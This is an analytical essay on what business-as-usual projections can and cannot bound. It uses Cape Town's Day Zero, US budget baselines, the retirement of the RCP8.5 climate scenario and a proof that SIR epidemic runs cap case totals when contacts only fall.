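# Business-as-usual projections of catastrophe: what they can bound, and what leaving out feedback does to them

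## What a business-as-usual projection is and what it can bound

A business-as-usual (BAU) projection is a calculation of how some quantity will develop if stated responses to it, such as government policies, people's habits or the pace of a trend, stay as they are. Analysts make such projections for public debt, water supplies, epidemics, the climate, natural resources, the survival of humanity and, more recently, the abilities of artificial intelligence. Readers often take the result as a worst case, or as the earliest date on which a disaster could arrive. They are sometimes right, depending on what the calculation leaves out, especially feedback, meaning the ways a growing problem affects its own causes.

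Cape Town's water crisis of 2018 shows the method at its simplest. The city draws on six dams, which it shares with farms and smaller towns and which depend almost entirely on rain. During the worst drought on record the city government chose a threshold: once the dams fell to 13.5% of capacity, it would disconnect much of the city from the pipes and have residents fetch 25 litres each from distribution points. Day Zero was the name for the date on which that would happen. In the City of Cape Town's *Water Outlook 2018* (2018), officials explained how they arrived at it. Every week they took the average volume that users had lately been drawing from the system and ran it forward until the level reached 13.5%, with no allowance for rain or for any further cut in use. In rough terms:

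weeks left = (present level − 13.5) ÷ (weekly fall), with both in percentage points of capacity.

On 22 January, Cape Town's dam level was falling by 1.4 percentage points a week, and Day Zero was projected for 12 April. By 22 March, the level was falling by 0.4 points a week, and the projected date had moved into August, well past the expected start of the rains. By then the national water department had stopped releasing water to irrigation boards that had used up their allocations, and agriculture's share of the water drawn had dropped from 48% to 4%. A neighbouring catchment had also sent a large transfer, and residents were using less. By July 2018, according to Engineering News' *Cape Town reassesses future water mix after dodging Day Zero bullet*, the dams stood at just over 43% and Day Zero had moved to 2020, provided that the restrictions stayed in force.

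The January projection was wrong as a forecast of what Cape Town would look like on 12 April. But it also described what would follow if people kept using water at the January rate and no rain fell, and later events don't count against that claim because people did not keep using water at that rate. The public did not always understand the projection as conditional. Quartz's *Cape Town's drought doomsday clock has been pushed back* reported that the moving date risked eroding trust in the model. Limberg, speaking for the City, answered that it had been "an honest assessment in that point in time".

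### What a projection holds fixed

Every business-as-usual projection holds something constant, and the first step in reading one is to find out what. Cape Town's officials held behaviour constant, assuming that farms, households and dam managers would all keep taking as much water as they recently had.

Other projections hold policy fixed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with budget estimates, regularly projects federal finances ten years ahead, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay unchanged. CBO (2026) projected on this basis that federal debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, above the previous high of 106% in 1946. These projections still allow people's behaviour to change. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that the agency's analysts routinely estimate how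 people respond to policy, including which crops farmers grow and which benefits households claim, and account for how changes in the size of the economy affect the budget. So two projections can both be called "business as usual" and have very little in common. Some climate baselines leave out policy altogether.

What stays frozen can even be the shape of a trend. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning about two thousand years. Their formula was, near enough:

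population in year *t* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles every time the remaining time halves, and at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the formula divides by zero and the population becomes infinite. The projection holds fixed the rule that more people always means faster growth, so the growth rate climbs throughout. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that real population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. For 2016 the formula gives about 17 billion people, more than twice the actual population.

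A baseline, as the term is used here, is the run against which analysts compare others. CBO, for example, uses its budget projections as the benchmark for judging whether new legislation breaks budget rules. Many writers use "baseline" and "business as usual" interchangeably because the same run is often both, but "business as usual" refers to the assumptions behind a run rather than to how people use it.

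### Forecasts, projections, stress tests and bounds

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a conditional projection is a claim about what will happen if certain assumptions hold. The CPUC's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, a glossary from California's utilities regulator that borrows the wording of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a climate forecast as the result of an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I* distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". Waiting is enough to test a forecast, but it tests a conditional projection only if the assumptions come true.

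Readers easily confuse projections with forecasts, as they did with von Foerster's date. *Time* reported that he did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity, and in 1962 he and his co-authors published "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" in *Science*. When the day came, articles including UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) still reported it as a failed forecast.

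The distinction can also be a way to avoid responsibility. Demographers at official agencies have long called their figures projections, which leaves the responsibility with whoever plans a school or a pension fund around them. A conditional projection can also contain forecasts. CBO's staff forecast interest rates and economic growth as best they can, then compute the debt assuming the laws don't change. That is how CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* can say that the baseline is not a prediction and, in the next sentence, call the projections the agency's "best estimates".

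In a stress test, regulators pick a bad event and ask whether an institution would survive it. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, tested 32 large banks against a hypothetical two-year recession in which unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The banks passed. FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* (2026) puts their combined losses at nearly $708 billion, with their highest-quality capital falling from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. Because regulators chose the 10% figure, passing the test does not show how likely such a recession is or whether a deeper one could happen.

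A bound makes the strongest claim. If the stated assumptions hold, an upper bound is a value that the true outcome will not exceed, and an earliest-date bound is a date before which the outcome will not cross a stated threshold. A bound can be far too pessimistic and still be correct, though it may be useless.

Bounds can also be set without a projection. Casman, Ha-duong and Morgan, in *Response to the Critique*, defended using them for causes of death that nobody understands well enough to assign probabilities to. If analysts estimate a wide range for each of these causes and add them to the deaths from well-known causes, the total can far exceed the number of deaths that occurred. They argued that it is better to cap what the poorly understood causes can contribute. Suppose a disease killed 1,000 people and well-understood causes account for at least 850 of them. Then all other causes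 together account for at most 150. Greenland (2004), in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, called the method "logically incomplete" and open to serious misuse. For example, if experts had overestimated the well-understood causes above and the right figure was 700, the other causes could have killed 300 people, twice the supposed maximum. Greenland treats reliance on questionable expert judgement as a problem for risk assessment in general, not only for bounding.

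### Size, running total and date

A bound on harm can apply to its size at any given moment (and so its peak), its running total, or the date on which it crosses some threshold. An upper bound on one of these can leave the others unbounded.

A business-as-usual projection can put an upper bound on a total without bounding the worst year or how early a threshold is crossed. Suppose a government projects a deficit of 5 units a year for ten years, which would add 50 to its debt. It then borrows 8 a year for three years and 2 a year for the remaining seven, for a total of 38. That is less than the projected 50, but the largest annual deficit is 8 rather than 5. If lenders lose confidence once the new debt reaches 20, they do so during the third year, whereas under the projection this would have happened at the end of the fourth.

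If the projected total is at or above the true total at every moment, the true total cannot reach any level before the projection does, so the projection also gives an earliest possible date for every threshold. A ceiling on the final total alone gives no date. Knowing when a threshold will be reached is also not enough to work out the size of what follows. For example, nobody could use the date on which Cape Town's dams would fall to 13.5% to work out how long they would stay there.

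A curve that runs off to infinity can still lie below the real values for part of its course, so it may fail as a ceiling. World population was running above the doomsday curve in 1987, when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*.

### Feedback

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change comes back to affect itself. Balancing feedback opposes the change. As Cape Town's dam levels fell, the City tightened restrictions and charged punitive prices for heavy use, so people used less water and the levels fell more slowly. Reinforcing feedback strengthens the change. If a government borrows to pay the interest on its debt, it will owe more interest next year. CBO's ten-year projections include this loop. The deficit before interest shrinks from 2.6% of GDP in 2026 to 2.1% in 2036, but net interest grows from 3.2% to 4.6%, so the total deficit grows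 from 5.8% to 6.7%.

A quantity is endogenous if the model calculates it and exogenous if the modeller supplies it. In CBO's projections, interest payments are endogenous and tax law is exogenous. These terms describe only how the model treats a quantity. In Cape Town, water use responded to the level of the dams, but in the Day Zero calculation it was a number that officials entered afresh each week. Models usually omit a feedback in this way, because the modeller enters as a fixed input something that reacts in reality.

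A projection of a water shortage can miss badly with no feedback involved, because saving water doesn't make it rain. In Corpus Christi, Texas, early projections for 2026 had a water emergency arriving as soon as May. Spring rains moved the date to September 2027. WTOP News' *Floodwater delays Corpus Christi's water emergency until fall 2028* (2026) reported that floodwater then moved it to September 2028. The largest reservoir had gone from 7.9% to 24% full in a week.

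### When a projection is a ceiling

A business-as-usual projection is a guaranteed ceiling only if everything it leaves out would reduce the harm or delay it. If some omissions would have the opposite effect, the outcome may still fall below the projection, but nobody can know that in advance without working out which effects are larger.

Cape Town came close to meeting the condition. The Constantiaberg Bulletin reported the City's projected dates for Day Zero under three amounts of winter rain: 15 July 2018 with no rain at all, February 2019 with less rain than in 2017, and the winter of 2019 with the same rain as in 2017. The City called the July date its worst case, and as far as rain goes it was, because rain can only add water. But all three dates also assumed that the city would use less than 450 million litres a day, and the City conceded in its March outlook that it was not yet achieving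 the required savings. Heavier use would have brought Day Zero forward, so the July date was a bound on the earliest date only if use stayed below that limit.

CBO's baseline is not an upper bound on deficits, and CBO does not intend it to be one. It aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which is sensible for an estimate, but new laws can raise deficits as easily as lower them. CBO estimates that between January 2025 and February 2026, a single act of Congress added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits and immigration measures added $0.5 trillion, while higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. After all other revisions, projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 were $1.4 trillion higher than in the January 2025 baseline.

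People make BAU projections anyway, mostly to show the consequences of inaction or to set a deadline rather than to bound anything. The IPCC (2014) describes baseline scenarios as counterfactuals that show how much would be emitted without further policy effort, and Cape Town published its date every week while it was asking each resident to live on 50 litres a day. Corpus Christi has about $1 billion of water projects under way, and its city manager welcomed the new date because it gave the city time to bring them into service before an emergency.

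The response is also hard to model. CBO does not try to predict how Congress will amend the law, but it does show what would happen under some of the alternatives that Congress has discussed. To predict amendments, a nonpartisan agency would have to publish its guesses about how the members of Congress it works for will vote.

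## Choosing what to hold fixed: the baselines of climate research

To calculate future warming, climate scientists need a path of future emissions, and that path depends on what its makers hold fixed. For more than a decade the highest path in common use was RCP8.5, later joined by the similar SSP5-8.5. A new set of paths replaced them in 2026. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new paths through the same simple climate model. SSP5-8.5 gave 4.6 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 1850–1900, and the highest of the new paths gave 3.3 °C. Because the climate model was the same, the 1.3 °C difference comes entirely from assumptions about what people will do, above all how much coal they will burn.

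### How RCP8.5 came to be called business as usual

Emissions scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy, energy and land use. Modellers supply the population, the rate of economic growth, the cost of each technology and any climate policy. The model then calculates which fuels people use and how much greenhouse gas they emit, and climate modellers use those emissions as input.

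Large climate models take a lot of computing time, so around 2010 researchers picked four published scenarios for everyone to use, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, meaning the change in the Earth's energy balance since pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. In 2011 forcing was about 2.3. The researchers wanted the four to span the published range, and for the highest, RCP8.5, they chose a scenario near the 90th percentile of the baselines, which in climate research usually means scenarios without climate policy. About a tenth of the published baselines had higher forcing, so RCP8.5 was not an upper bound even for the scenarios already published. They warned against reading any of the four as a forecast or an absolute bound.

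In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) assumed no climate policy, a world population of 12 billion by 2100, slow income growth, and renewable costs that fell by less than 10% each time capacity doubled. They also assumed that energy intensity, the energy used to produce a unit of economic output, would fall by 0.5% a year, although it had fallen by about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. After a century at 0.5% a year, a unit of output still takes 61% of the energy it took at the start, compared with 37% at 1% a year. For the same economic output, the slower decline makes energy use about two-thirds higher by 2100.

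Fossil fuels meet most of this demand in the model because there are few cheap alternatives. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, reports that annual carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Riahi and colleagues themselves put the rise in coal at almost tenfold. Part of the difference may come from different starting years, because coal use grew quickly in the 2000s.

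Riahi and colleagues, who built the RCP8.5 scenario, called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case", meaning that it assumed low incomes and slow gains in efficiency. Later users dropped the qualification. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, found that studies of climate impacts often called the scenario "business as usual", implying that it was the likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

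Energy modellers used "business as usual" to mean a world that takes no steps to control emissions, while many climate scientists used it to mean a continuation of the trend since 1950. RCP8.5 fits only the first meaning, because it assumes that energy intensity improves at half its historical rate and that the world turns back towards coal.

### The dispute over coal and running totals

Critics first challenged the baselines' assumptions about coal. In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) examined 200 no-policy scenarios from 14 models. In the middle three-fifths of the scenarios, coal production grew by between 140% and 400% from 2016 to 2100. They traced this growth to a 1997 theory that companies keep getting better at extraction, so that deposits too poor to mine today become worth mining later. Modellers who apply the theory over a century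 can treat nearly all the coal in the ground as usable fuel. When oil and gas run short, the model switches to coal and even converts it to liquid fuel.

In *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (2016), Ritchie and Dowlatabadi explained that modellers had relied on old estimates that coal reserves would last 300 years or more at the current rate of use. Over the following two decades, better surveys cut the estimates of total reserves by two-thirds. In the 2017 paper they concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and that researchers should stop giving it priority, though they allowed that modellers might find some other route to the same forcing. Their objection was to the coal assumption and did not depend on climate policy, because they thought that even a world with no climate laws would be very unlikely to burn as much coal as RCP8.5 assumes.

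Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They said RCP8.5 had become less plausible with every year in which clean energy got cheaper and coal use did not grow. Their argument relied mostly on what had happened since the scenario was built, whereas Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had found a fault in its construction.

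Later that year, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 on the basis of cumulative CO2 emissions, a good measure to use because they determine most of the warming. In a passage reproduced by TABLE, a website on food systems, they reported that RCP8.5 agreed with historical cumulative emissions to within 1% and was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They also considered its emissions in 2100 still highly plausible.

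Hausfather and Peters answered that RCP8.5 was a problematic scenario even for near-term emissions. Cumulative emissions can still match a scenario after annual emissions have diverged from it. Suppose a scenario has emissions rising by one unit a year, from 31 in the first year to 40 in the tenth, while real emissions stay at 35.5. Both add up to 355 over the decade, but by the tenth year the scenario is 4.5 units too high and the gap is growing. Something similar happened with RCP8.5. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck* that annual emissions roughly followed it until the early 2010s, then flattened, and over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways. The match that Schwalm and his co-authors found could justify using RCP8.5 to plan for 2040, but it is weak support for using it to plan for 2100, because most of the scenario's emissions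 come in the second half of the century.

The climate scientist Michael Mann raised an objection that applies whatever emissions turn out to be. As the planet warms, land and oceans may absorb less of the CO2 that people emit, and thawing or drying soils may release more of their own. This carbon-cycle feedback amplifies warming, so emissions well below those of RCP8.5 could still bring high warming. Earlier rounds of the common climate experiments left out this uncertainty because modelling groups all started from the same CO2 concentrations, which fixed in advance how much of the gas stayed in the air. In the new round, groups whose models can calculate concentrations from emissions will do so.

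Mann's point is a good reason to study very warm futures, but it doesn't support the coal assumptions. The simple climate model Hausfather used already allows for uncertainty in the carbon cycle, and it gives about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 if today's policies continue.

The IPCC changed its wording gradually. Its 2013 report gave a best estimate of 4.3 °C of warming by the end of the century under RCP8.5. In its next assessment, published in 2021 and 2022, the IPCC still used SSP5-8.5 for the top of its range, at 4.4 °C, but judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low without ruling them out.

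### The scenarios that replaced it

Every six to seven years the world's climate-modelling groups run a shared set of experiments, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the IPCC draws on the results. In April 2026 Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design of the emissions scenarios for the seventh round in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

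President Trump responded in May by announcing that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. As McSweeney and colleagues point out, the IPCC neither wrote nor retired the RCP8.5 scenario, which was never a forecast.

The new set starts from the policies in force in 2025 and lets them weaken, stay as they are or strengthen. It has no baseline without climate policy. Kikstra, Högner and colleagues (2026) report in *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes* that modelling teams produced about 90 candidate scenarios, from which the organisers selected seven. Hausfather calculated the warming figures below from the emissions data, which became public on 1 September 2026.

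| Scenario | Policy and emissions | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back current policies | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
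| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5 °C by more, then large-scale CO2 removal | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as is plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

High has about half the cumulative CO2 of SSP5-8.5, which emits roughly 7,600 billion tonnes over the same years. Estimates based on the placeholder emissions in the April design paper gave median warming of about 3.3 °C for High and 2.8 °C for Medium. The final data moved these medians by no more than 0.1 °C, even though fossil emissions in High fell by about a fifth, from 4,349 billion tonnes in the April version to 3,438 in the final one (Pielke 2026, *The Retreat Continues*). Warming also depends on other gases. RCP8.5, for example, produces more warming than SSP5-8.5 (4.9 °C against 4.6 °C) from less CO2, because its makers assumed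 much more methane and nitrous oxide.

Part of the improvement in 2100 is a delay in warming. Under Medium, the world passes 2 °C around 2050 and 3 °C around 2110, and has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150. Under High, it passes 2 °C in the 2040s and 3 °C in the 2080s. By 2150 it has about a 60% chance of exceeding 4 °C and about a 20% chance of exceeding 5 °C, so median warming is between 4 and 5 °C. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, written when only the placeholder data were public, predicted that High would reach the old top scenario's 2100 level of warming around 2150. The other five scenarios all reach net-zero CO2 by 2100, and their designers intend warming to fall slowly afterwards.

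Van Vuuren and colleagues asked for the High scenario to be "as high as plausible", so it is the closest in the set to an upper bound on emissions. That bound rests on the judgement of the scenario's designers, who attach no probabilities to any scenario and accept that the future may fall outside the whole range. High is even less of an upper bound on temperature, because one in twenty runs of the climate model under it ends above 4.4 °C in 2100, not far below the median for SSP5-8.5.

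### Why the top scenario fell

People who agree that RCP8.5 should have been dropped still disagree about why. Some of the scientists behind the new set of scenarios say that the world changed course. One of them, Chris Smith, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but that "we've now made it an implausible future" by curbing emissions. His co-author Andrew King makes the same argument for a general audience in his 2026 article *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, whose title continues "because action is making a difference".

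On the other account, the world was never heading there. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. was already promoting Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's verdict in November 2017, when he called their paper "hugely significant" in *Roger Pielke Jr.: the politics of unlikely climate scenarios*. He now describes the successive cuts to the top scenario as a retreat, and wants researchers to reconsider tens of thousands of studies that relied on the old versions. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to build both the old and the new scenarios, says that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome". This is a limited concession, since a scenario can be unlikely and still plausible, and he maintains that RCP8.5 was always meant to explore a low-probability risk.

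Hausfather and colleagues try to measure how much of the drop in projected warming is progress and how much corrects a baseline that was too high. Medium ends up about 1.7 °C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5. Counting all of that as progress assumes that the world had been heading for RCP8.5. They think the average of the no-policy baselines in the IPCC's database, about 3.5 °C, is a fairer guess. Against the 2.8 °C they then had for Medium, that leaves roughly 0.7 °C of progress, and the remaining 1 °C is correction. With the final figure of 2.9 °C, progress is 0.6 °C, a difference well within the uncertainty of the method.

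As support, they cite two estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement. The International Energy Agency expected 3.5 °C of warming, and Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors governments' policies, expected 3.6 °C. Climate Action Tracker's own projection for current policies has since dropped to 2.6 °C, which would make the progress about 1 °C.

The average of the baselines could be wrong in either direction. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticised the coal use assumed in no-policy scenarios in general. If they are right, many of the baselines in the average may also be too high, and 0.7 °C would overstate the progress. On the other hand, the database dates from 2022 and already includes some of the fall in clean-energy costs since 2011, so it probably understates the warming the world was heading for when RCP8.5 came out. The 0.7 °C can only be an estimate, because nobody can observe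 the world that did not act.

It is also hard to say what counts as a response. Solar power got cheap partly because the US government paid for research in the 1970s, Germany and Japan subsidised installation in the 1990s and 2000s, and China then invested heavily. A modeller who treats the price of solar panels as a fixed input will attribute to luck some of the fall in price that policy caused. On balance, the evidence favours a mixed answer. A tripling of emissions was probably never realistic, as Hausfather and colleagues come close to saying, but a doubling was possible in 2011, and the world is no longer heading for one.

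How much this matters for older research depends on how each study used RCP8.5. A study that presents harvests in 2090 under RCP8.5 as the expected future needs redoing. One that reports what happens to harvests at 4 °C of warming is still informative, because the world can reach 4 °C more slowly or with a more sensitive climate. Hausfather and colleagues add that the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming.

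### What a modeller has to write down

A baseline's description should first state its policy assumption and explain what "none", "current" or "rollback" means. RCP8.5, for example, assumed no climate policy, but Riahi and colleagues included planned air-pollution laws up to 2030 and assumed that countries would keep cutting pollution as they grew richer. Those cuts raise the projected temperature, because sulphur pollution cools the planet.

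"Current policy" is just as open to interpretation. In their Medium scenario, Van Vuuren and colleagues count only measures that governments are implementing, and leave out pledges and net-zero targets not backed by law. They keep those measures in place to the end of the century and add no new ones. Climate Action Tracker also projects current policies and gets 2.6 °C for 2100 instead of 2.9 °C. Neither figure is a bound, because governments can strengthen or weaken their policies. Some modellers now simulate policy within the model instead of choosing it themselves.

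The High scenario requires a political reversal that rolls back climate policy, together with a lack of progress in low-emission technology. Van Vuuren and colleagues say it is "not a 'business-as-usual' scenario". Pielke expects some researchers to use it as the baseline anyway and proposes the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium instead. That range includes some strengthening of policy, which is reasonable for a forecast but defeats the purpose of a baseline meant to show what happens when policy stays as it is.

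The start date matters because it determines which recent trends the modeller extends. RCP8.5 came out after a decade in which global emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly half, when rapid growth in coal looked normal. Someone who started five years later would have seen coal level off. Scenarios also become outdated. The SSP scenarios used observations up to 2015, so several of the projected years had already passed when the IPCC finished its first volume on them in 2021. The CMIP7 scenarios match observed emissions up to 2023 and begin to diverge in 2026.

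Modellers also need to list each trend they assume, because freezing policy does not determine what happens to prices, population or efficiency. In the Medium scenario, technology keeps developing while climate policy stays fixed. In the High scenario, the rapid fall in the cost of renewables may stop, perhaps because scarce materials for panels and batteries become hard to trade. Two modellers could agree on policy and start date and still project very different coal use.

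Van Vuuren and colleagues also assume that climate change does no damage to farming, energy use or economic growth in any of their seven scenarios. They leave this damage out because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate it, and including it from the start would count it twice. The models also cover only some of the possible effects. They accept that their judgement of what is plausible is therefore conditional on there being no such damage. This matters most for High, where people in a world more than 3 °C warmer go on producing and burning fuel as if the warming had done them no harm.

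## Finding whether a missing feedback makes the projection too high or too low

All seven of the new climate scenarios leave out climate damage, and it isn't obvious whether that makes the results too high or too low. A damaged economy produces less and burns less fuel, which suggests that emissions in the High scenario are too high. But people in a hotter world run more air conditioning, and governments short of money may put off replacing their coal plants. A similar question arises for every process left out of a business-as-usual run, and a short argument answers it when the run follows a single quantity.

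### One quantity

Write x for the quantity, which could be a debt or the number of people who have caught a disease, and dx/dt for how fast it is growing. In the business-as-usual run, growth depends only on the current level, so dx/dt = f(x) for some rule f. In reality, something also holds growth back by an amount g:

dx/dt = f(x) − g, where g is never negative

The amount g can depend on the date, on x, or on what people remember of the last crisis. If the run and the real quantity start at the same level, the real quantity never rises above the run. To do so, it would first have to equal the run. Both would then have the same x and so the same f(x), and the real quantity would be growing no faster than the run, so it could not pass the run. The run is therefore an upper bound at every date, and the real quantity cannot reach any threshold before the run does.

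Mathematicians call this result the comparison lemma, and Ramm (2012), in *Large-time behavior of solutions to evolution problems*, proves it in two stages. Ramm first assumes that one quantity always grows strictly more slowly than the other at any given level. To catch up, the slower quantity would have to grow at least as fast as the other at the moment they meet, which contradicts the assumption. To cover cases where the growth rates can be equal, Ramm lowers the first quantity's growth rate by 1/n, applies the strict result, and lets n increase without limit.

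A projection can fail as a ceiling when the real growth rate is allowed to equal the projected one and the growth rule is infinitely steep somewhere. Under dx/dt = 2√x, for example, a quantity that starts at zero can stay there forever or grow as t². If the business-as-usual run is the flat solution, the ceiling is zero, and the real quantity could rise above it even though the projection leaves out no process. Ramm uses the largest solution as the ceiling. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, instead require the rule to be "locally Lipschitz", which rules out infinite steepness. The rules in ordinary projections nearly always meet this condition.

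If the missing process adds an amount h to growth, as when better AI speeds up AI research, the same reasoning makes the run a floor, and the real quantity reaches every threshold no later than the run does. Suppose x starts at 100 and grows continuously at 5% a year in the run, doubling in 13.9 years. If the run leaves out a process that removes 2 units a year, x actually takes 19.6 years to double, whereas if the process adds 2 units a year, x takes 10.8 years.

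When both kinds of process are missing, a modeller who can show that h never exceeds g can still treat the projection as an upper bound. But showing this requires estimates of both, and leaving the processes out was meant to avoid that work.

The lemma compares growth at the same level, not on the same date. The run remains a ceiling even if the real quantity grows faster on a particular day, which can happen when the run has already levelled off and the real quantity is still climbing towards it.

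### The SIR model of an epidemic

Kermack and McKendrick published the SIR model of epidemics in 1927. It divides a population into the share S who are susceptible to a disease, the share I who have it and can pass it on, and the share R who have recovered or died. The shares add up to 1 and change as follows:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The contact rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. It depends on how often people meet and how easily the disease passes between them. Infected people recover or die at rate γ, so the average illness lasts 1/γ days. Dividing β by γ gives the reproduction number R0, the number of people one infected person infects over the illness when everyone else is susceptible. Despite the notation, R0 is not the starting value of R.

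The business-as-usual run holds β fixed while the epidemic spreads. It still contains one balancing loop, in which the epidemic slows as it uses up susceptible people. Infections grow as long as R0 × S is above 1.

With R0 = 2.5, infections peak when the susceptible share, S, has fallen to 40%. About 23% of the population is ill at that point, and they go on infecting others, so the total infected rises past 60%. The share who are never infected, s, satisfies −ln(s) = R0(1 − s), which gives about 11% for R0 = 2.5, so about 89% catch the disease.

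### Why total cases stay under the run

Now suppose people meet less often once the epidemic starts, so the real contact rate, b, can change from day to day for any reason but never exceeds β. The SIR model has several linked quantities and the lemma applies to only one, so the proof first has to reduce the epidemic to a single quantity, R.

Susceptible people catch the disease at a rate of bI per person per day, which is at most βI. Over the same day R grows by γI. So each time R grows by a small amount, the logarithm of S falls by at most β/γ times that amount, and β/γ is R0. Adding up from the start of the epidemic, when S was S0 and R was zero,

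S ≥ S0·exp(−R0·R)

Since everyone is in one of the three groups, I is 1 − R − S, and therefore

dR/dt ≤ γ(1 − R − S0·exp(−R0·R))

In the business-as-usual run, b equals β throughout, so both inequalities become equalities. The right-hand side then gives the growth rate of R as a function of R alone, and the real R never grows faster than this function allows. By the comparison lemma, the real R is at or below the run's R at every date. Total cases are 1 − S, which is at most 1 − S0·exp(−R0·R). This bound increases with R and holds with equality in the run, so real total cases are also at or below the run's at every date.

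The same inequality bounds how many people are ill at once. I is never more than 1 − R − S0·exp(−R0·R), and the maximum of that expression over all R is the run's 23% peak. Franco (2020), in *A feedback SIR (fSIR) model highlights advantages and limitations of infection-dependent mitigation*, proved that the peak is lower when people respond to the current number of infections. The inequality shows that the peak is no higher than in the run under any pattern of contacts that stays at or below β.

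The run also gives the earliest date on which illness could reach a given level. Until the run peaks, the expression increases with R, and the real R is no higher than the run's, so the real number of people ill at once is no higher than in the run. A hospital with beds for 5% of the population will not fill before the date the run gives.

### How loose the ceiling is

To see how much room the ceiling leaves, Baker (2020), in *Reactive Social distancing in a SIR model of epidemics such as COVID-19*, replaced the fixed contact rate with one that falls as infections rise and recovers as they fall. With R0 = 2.5, the effective reproduction number at the start becomes

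2.5 ÷ (1 + I/c)

where c is the share of people ill at once that makes everyone halve their contacts. Baker found exact formulas for the peak and the final total, and they give these results:

| Contacts halve when this share is ill at once | Highest share ill at once | Share who ever catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Never (the business-as-usual run) | 23% | 89% |
| 50% | 16% | 82% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 65% |
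| 0.1% | 0.15% | 60% |

In the most cautious case, infections climb to about 0.15% and then level off, because at that level people have cut their contacts just enough that each infected person infects one other on average. The 23% ceiling on the peak is then about 150 times too high.

The total approaches 60% very slowly. If an illness lasts ten days on average, the value Franco used, a year on this plateau adds only about 5% of the population to the total. Reaching half of the eventual 60% takes nearly eight years. The run, however, is over within about six months, so at the end of the first year the ceiling is 89% and the real total is about 5%. The ceiling is true, but anyone who used it to order that year's vaccines would order far too many.

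In the very long run, the ceiling is much closer to the share of people infected. Even with extreme caution, about 60% of the population is eventually infected, because people in Baker's model relax as infections fall, and the epidemic can end for good only once fewer than 40% of them are susceptible. A vaccine that arrived in the second year would lower that total. Even without one, extreme caution spares about 29% of the population, roughly a third of those infected in the business-as-usual run, and delays most of the other infections by years.

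### Infections late in the epidemic

The run gives a ceiling on the number of people ill at once only until its peak. After that, its infections fall towards zero because few susceptible people are left, while the cautious population still has plenty. A year into the epidemic, the run has practically nobody ill, and the most cautious population in the table still has about 0.14% ill. Franco simulated a population that halves its contacts when 1% are ill, and found that infections persisted long after the unmitigated epidemic had burned out. Three years on, the cautious population could still have another large outbreak if it dropped its precautions, but the unmitigated population could not.

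The comparison lemma does not prevent this because it does not automatically extend to several linked quantities. Panja and Platzer give a small counterexample in which x grows at a rate of −y and y never changes. If both start at 0, they stay there. If x starts at 0 and y at −1, neither starts higher than in the first case, yet x grows by one unit in each unit of time and overtakes the x that stays at 0. The lemma does extend to several quantities if raising one of them never slows the growth of another, a condition called quasimonotonicity.

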